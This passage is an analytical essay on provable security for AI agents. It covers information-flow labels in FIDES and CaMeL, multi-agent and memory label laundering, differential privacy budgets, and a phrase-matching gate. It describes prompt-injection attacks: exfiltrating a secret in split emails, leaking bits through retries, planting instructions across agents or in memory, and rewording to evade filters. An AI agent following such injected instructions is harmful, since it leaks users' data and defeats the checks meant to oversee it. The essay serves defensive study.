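*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which also checks each tool call just before it happens. Information-flow control is an old method of labelling data and keeping the labels attached as a program uses the data. FIDES labels every message, argument and result as trusted or untrusted, and lists who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Cat may read one document, and Bob, Cat and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cat may read a text made from both. The agent can take a consequential action, such as a payment, only on trusted instructions, and it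 can send data only to people allowed to read it.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Let $g$ be the combined effect of a particular series of actions on the stored data, and write $d_1 =_L d_2$ when two sets of data have identical public parts. Then

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2).$$

The theorem guarantees that if the agent takes the same actions, changing the secrets doesn't change anything public. But secrets can affect which actions the agent takes, and the theorem doesn't cover what an observer learns from that. It also doesn't cover timing or network packet sizes, which the Whisper Leak attack exploited.

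### One secret in five emails

Suppose an agent may not send confidential data outside its organization. It has access to a ten-digit account number that only staff may read, and an attacker gets it to try to send the number to an outside address in five emails of two digits each. A filter that searches for account numbers would pass all five. With information-flow control, each pair of digits inherits the account number's list of permitted readers. The outside address isn't on that list, so the system blocks every email.

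Let $v_i$ be the data in the $i$-th email, $R(v_i)$ the people who may read it, and $C_i$ the recipients. The rule for the whole run is

$$\forall i \le k:\; C_i \subseteq R(v_i).$$

The rule applies to each email separately, so a run obeys it exactly when every email in the run does. Harm in a conversation is different, because harmless replies can add up to a harmful whole. An attacker gains nothing by spreading the emails over several days or accounts, as long as the labels last and every email goes through the check.

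Some useful rules can't be split up like this. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket its agent opens to be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. No check on a single call can establish that. Edit automata can enforce some rules of this kind by withholding actions until the sequence is acceptable. CaMeLoT instead relies on CaMeL writing its whole program in advance. It translates the program into a finite set of states, and a model checker examines every possible path for one that breaks the rule. If there is one, the privileged model gets a description of it and can repair the plan.

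This works because the checker has the complete plan before the agent does anything. But the guarantee is about the plan, so if one of CaMeL's own checks stops the program halfway, a ticket the agent has already opened may stay open.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, using GPT-4o, which newer models have long since replaced. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

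| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Without checks, 152 hidden instructions succeeded against the basic agent, but none succeeded against any design with checks once the researchers had removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. The average completion rate fell sharply, from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. FIDES's rate was still 8 points higher than that of the basic agent with checks, and 16 points higher with the stronger model o1. It does better because it hides untrusted results from the planning model, so reading one email doesn't make everything afterwards untrusted.

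CaMeL's checks also reduce task completion. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran it on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and the completion rate fell from 67% without policy checks to 38% with them. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because several banking tasks ask the agent to follow the instructions in a file, which the policy is meant to prevent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) likewise describes tasks that the two-model design can't solve because the steps are in untrusted data.

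Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, completed 75% of the banking tasks with its checks on. There were only 16 tasks, so its lead over CaMeL without checks could be chance, but its lead over CaMeL with checks is less likely to be. Randori's plans can mark a piece of untrusted data as trusted, which makes more tasks possible and leaves a record for an auditor. The agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told it to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file.

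### How labels get lost

CaMeL has no theorem comparable to the one for FIDES, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its tracking. Inserting an untrusted value into a fixed piece of text made the value trusted. The tracking also missed information revealed by steps that a program skips. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, labels the mark public, and removes it only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the mark stays in place and is still labeled public, even though it now reveals that the balance is high.

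A more serious leak comes through a channel that CaMeL doesn't check. When a policy blocks CaMeL's program, an ordinary loop outside the interpreter tries again. Whether an attempt is blocked can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak one bit, and that bit carries no label. A ten-digit account number has about 33.2 bits, so 34 attempts could reveal all of it. The attacker has again split the secret into pieces, which now bypass the check. CaMeL censors the error messages to reduce the leak, but without a formal guarantee.

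Garby and colleagues closed such gaps by putting the retry loop inside the tracked language. They gave a machine-checked proof that secrets can influence public results only through whether a program finishes. The theorem covers every program in their language, including programs a model writes while the agent is running. It still relies on a developer to label data sources correctly and put checks on sensitive tools.

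Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the database contained a hidden instruction to email the data elsewhere. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both kept to their plans. But the agent in charge put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the attacker's email to its program.

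The guarantee had failed for the system as a whole, although it had held for each agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in any system of two or more such agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, if agents can put a tool's results into each other's instructions. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, removes that ability by sending requests and data through separate channels and having the interpreter reject any request that depends on a tool's output.

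Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The structural argument is better evidence than these rates, because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test even without a defence. On another benchmark, with the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, separate CaMeL agents completed 13.4 percentage points fewer tasks than unprotected agents. Multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by less than one further point.

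Memory causes the same problem between sessions. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads "resume workflow PM-A011" on a web page and stores it as the user's own workflow. In a later session, the agent treats the stranger's instruction as the user's habit. When an older open model, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote the memories, 93% of such attacks succeeded in one set of invented cases. The paper proposes that a summary should never have more authority than its least trusted source. In its design, the platform keeps the source labels where the model can't rewrite them and checks them before any risky action. No unauthorised high-risk action got through in the tests as long as the labels were intact.

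Labels are harder to preserve when a model has to estimate which sources influenced a text. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records which memories were derived from which, estimates the strength of each link, and passes on an untrusted label only along links above a threshold. In one of its tests, the first link has a strength of 0.9 and each further link is 30% weaker, so the fifth has a strength of 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore catch a direct copy but lose the label after five rewrites. An attacker could exploit this by having the agent summarise a text repeatedly. Treating everything derived from untrusted text as untrusted is safer, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that this could block much of an agent's useful work.

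### A privacy budget that adds up

Differential privacy is a guarantee for people whose records are in a dataset, and its designers built it to survive repeated questions. A program that answers questions about the data adds random noise, so that no answer depends much on any one person. Let $x$ and $x'$ be datasets that differ in one person's record. In its pure form, the definition requires, for every set of possible answers $T$,

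$$\Pr[M(x)\in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in T].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including your record can make any answer at most 1.105 times as likely. After twenty such answers, the worst case is

$$\frac{\Pr[a_1,\dots,a_{20}\mid x]}{\Pr[a_1,\dots,a_{20}\mid x']} = \prod_{i=1}^{20}\frac{\Pr[a_i\mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1},x]}{\Pr[a_i\mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1},x']} \le (e^{0.1})^{20} = e^{2}.$$

The total privacy loss is at most 2, even if the analyst chooses each question after reading the previous answers, because the limit of 0.1 applies to every question the analyst could ask. The argument has the same form as the $p^k$ bound for conversations. But nobody can measure the worst-case $p$ of a language model, whereas the designer of a private system sets $\varepsilon$ by choosing how much noise to add.

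An $\varepsilon$ of 2 is not especially reassuring, because it allows a result that had a 1% chance without your record to have a 7.4% chance with it. But the guarantee weakens at a known rate, so the operator can stop answering when the privacy budget runs out.

*Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan and Wang, 2021) proves that privacy losses still add up when an attacker switches back and forth between several private systems. By contrast, standard zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can lose that property when several run at once. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) shows that privacy losses also add up when the analyst chooses each $\varepsilon$ along the way, although a tighter bound for long series of questions then needs changes.

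The operator has to keep one budget for everybody, because ten accounts with separate budgets of 2 could secretly pool their answers and raise the limit to 20. A shared budget makes hidden pooling harmless, but honest analysts also get no more answers once it is used up. Some organisations accept this kind of restriction. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the Census Bureau and large technology companies have deployed differential privacy.

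### Why harm has no such budget

Giving each of a model's replies a harm score of, say, 0.1 and stopping when the total reaches 2 would work only if the scores could be added. Glukhov and colleagues' measure of leakage is an attempt at something similar, but replies can leak more together than the sum of their scores, as the encrypted message and its key showed. Differential privacy avoids this problem because each program makes its random choices independently. A language model's replies, by contrast, all draw on the same knowledge, and they are useful largely because they fit together.

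Differential privacy also works because analysts usually want averages, and noise can hide individuals while leaving averages fairly accurate. But a pharmacist and a poisoner may want the same fact about a lethal dose, and noise that made the answer useless to the poisoner would make it useless to the pharmacist too. The harm also depends on what the person already knows and intends, neither of which appears in the text.

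Information-flow labels don't solve this. If two facts are public, everyone may read both, so everyone may read the combination. An operator could restrict one of the facts, but would first have to know that the combination was dangerous.

### What the successful designs share

Information-flow control and differential privacy both meet three conditions when they work. One condition, which security engineers call complete mediation, is that every action that could break the rule goes through the check.

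| Condition | Information-flow control | Differential privacy | A way to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | Every tool call goes through the check | Every answer adds noise and uses up budget | A retry loop outside the interpreter |
| State that persists across pieces | Labels | Total $\varepsilon$ spent | A memory that omits its source |
| A composition theorem | If every send obeys the rule, so does the run | The costs add up | Untrusted data in another agent's instructions |

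A design that meets only one of these conditions can still have an impressive-sounding theorem. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) checks text at six points in a team of AI agents, including user requests, tool results and stored memories. It compares each sentence with 20 known attack phrases and blocks the text if any sentence is too similar to one of them. Hossain and colleagues prove that the same text always gets the same verdict, whichever model runs the agents.

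The proof takes one line because the model isn't an input to the gate, so changing the model can't change the gate's verdict on a given text. This is useful because an operator can switch models without retesting the gate on old text, but a gate that let everything through would have the same property. The theorem doesn't show that the verdict is right or that the text will reach the gate, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge. The gate blocked all 30 memory attacks of one kind with each of two open models but none with GPT-5, possibly because the models had written different text into memory.

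The gate stopped all 30 attacks hidden in tool results on each of five models. But attackers who reworded direct requests to avoid the gate's listed phrases succeeded 57% to 67% of the time, almost as often as with no gate. Although the gate checks many channels, it keeps only the highest score of any single sentence. Like a guard that scores a document one window at a time, it therefore doesn't combine evidence from separate pieces.

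### Can a proof cover open-ended harm?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes a much more ambitious programme in which developers build a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that shows an AI system meets the specification within the model. Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world in enough detail to prove much about the most serious threats from AI. Nora Ammann, who worked on the original proposal, replied in 2025 that a guarantee can be a limit on probability rather than a certainty, within a model that accounts for its own uncertainty.

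The reply is fair, and information-flow control shows that a modest version of the programme works. It has to model only a program and a list of tools, and its specification is a rule about labels. Garby and colleagues' theorem even covers the software that calls the model. Moon and Varshney's containment proof holds for a similarly small world.

Dickson's objection is much stronger when the specification is "don't help anyone cause serious harm". Allowing for uncertainty doesn't help if nobody can write down which transcripts are acceptable. The two failures of Randori show how soon this problem appears. The agent did what its user asked, using data the user had told it to trust, and the only problem was the file's content. The CaMeL paper describes the same case and excludes it from its threat model. Complete mediation also fails, because people can combine a model's answers where the system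 can't check them.

Operators can often replace part of an open-ended rule with a narrow one. For example, "don't help a poisoner" has no formal definition, but "don't order a chemical on this list without a pharmacist's approval" does. A check on every order can enforce the narrow rule however the attacker divides up the conversation. If the attacker could split the order itself into small quantities, the check would need a running total for each buyer. The check still wouldn't stop the agent from explaining how to use the chemical to someone who had bought it elsewhere.
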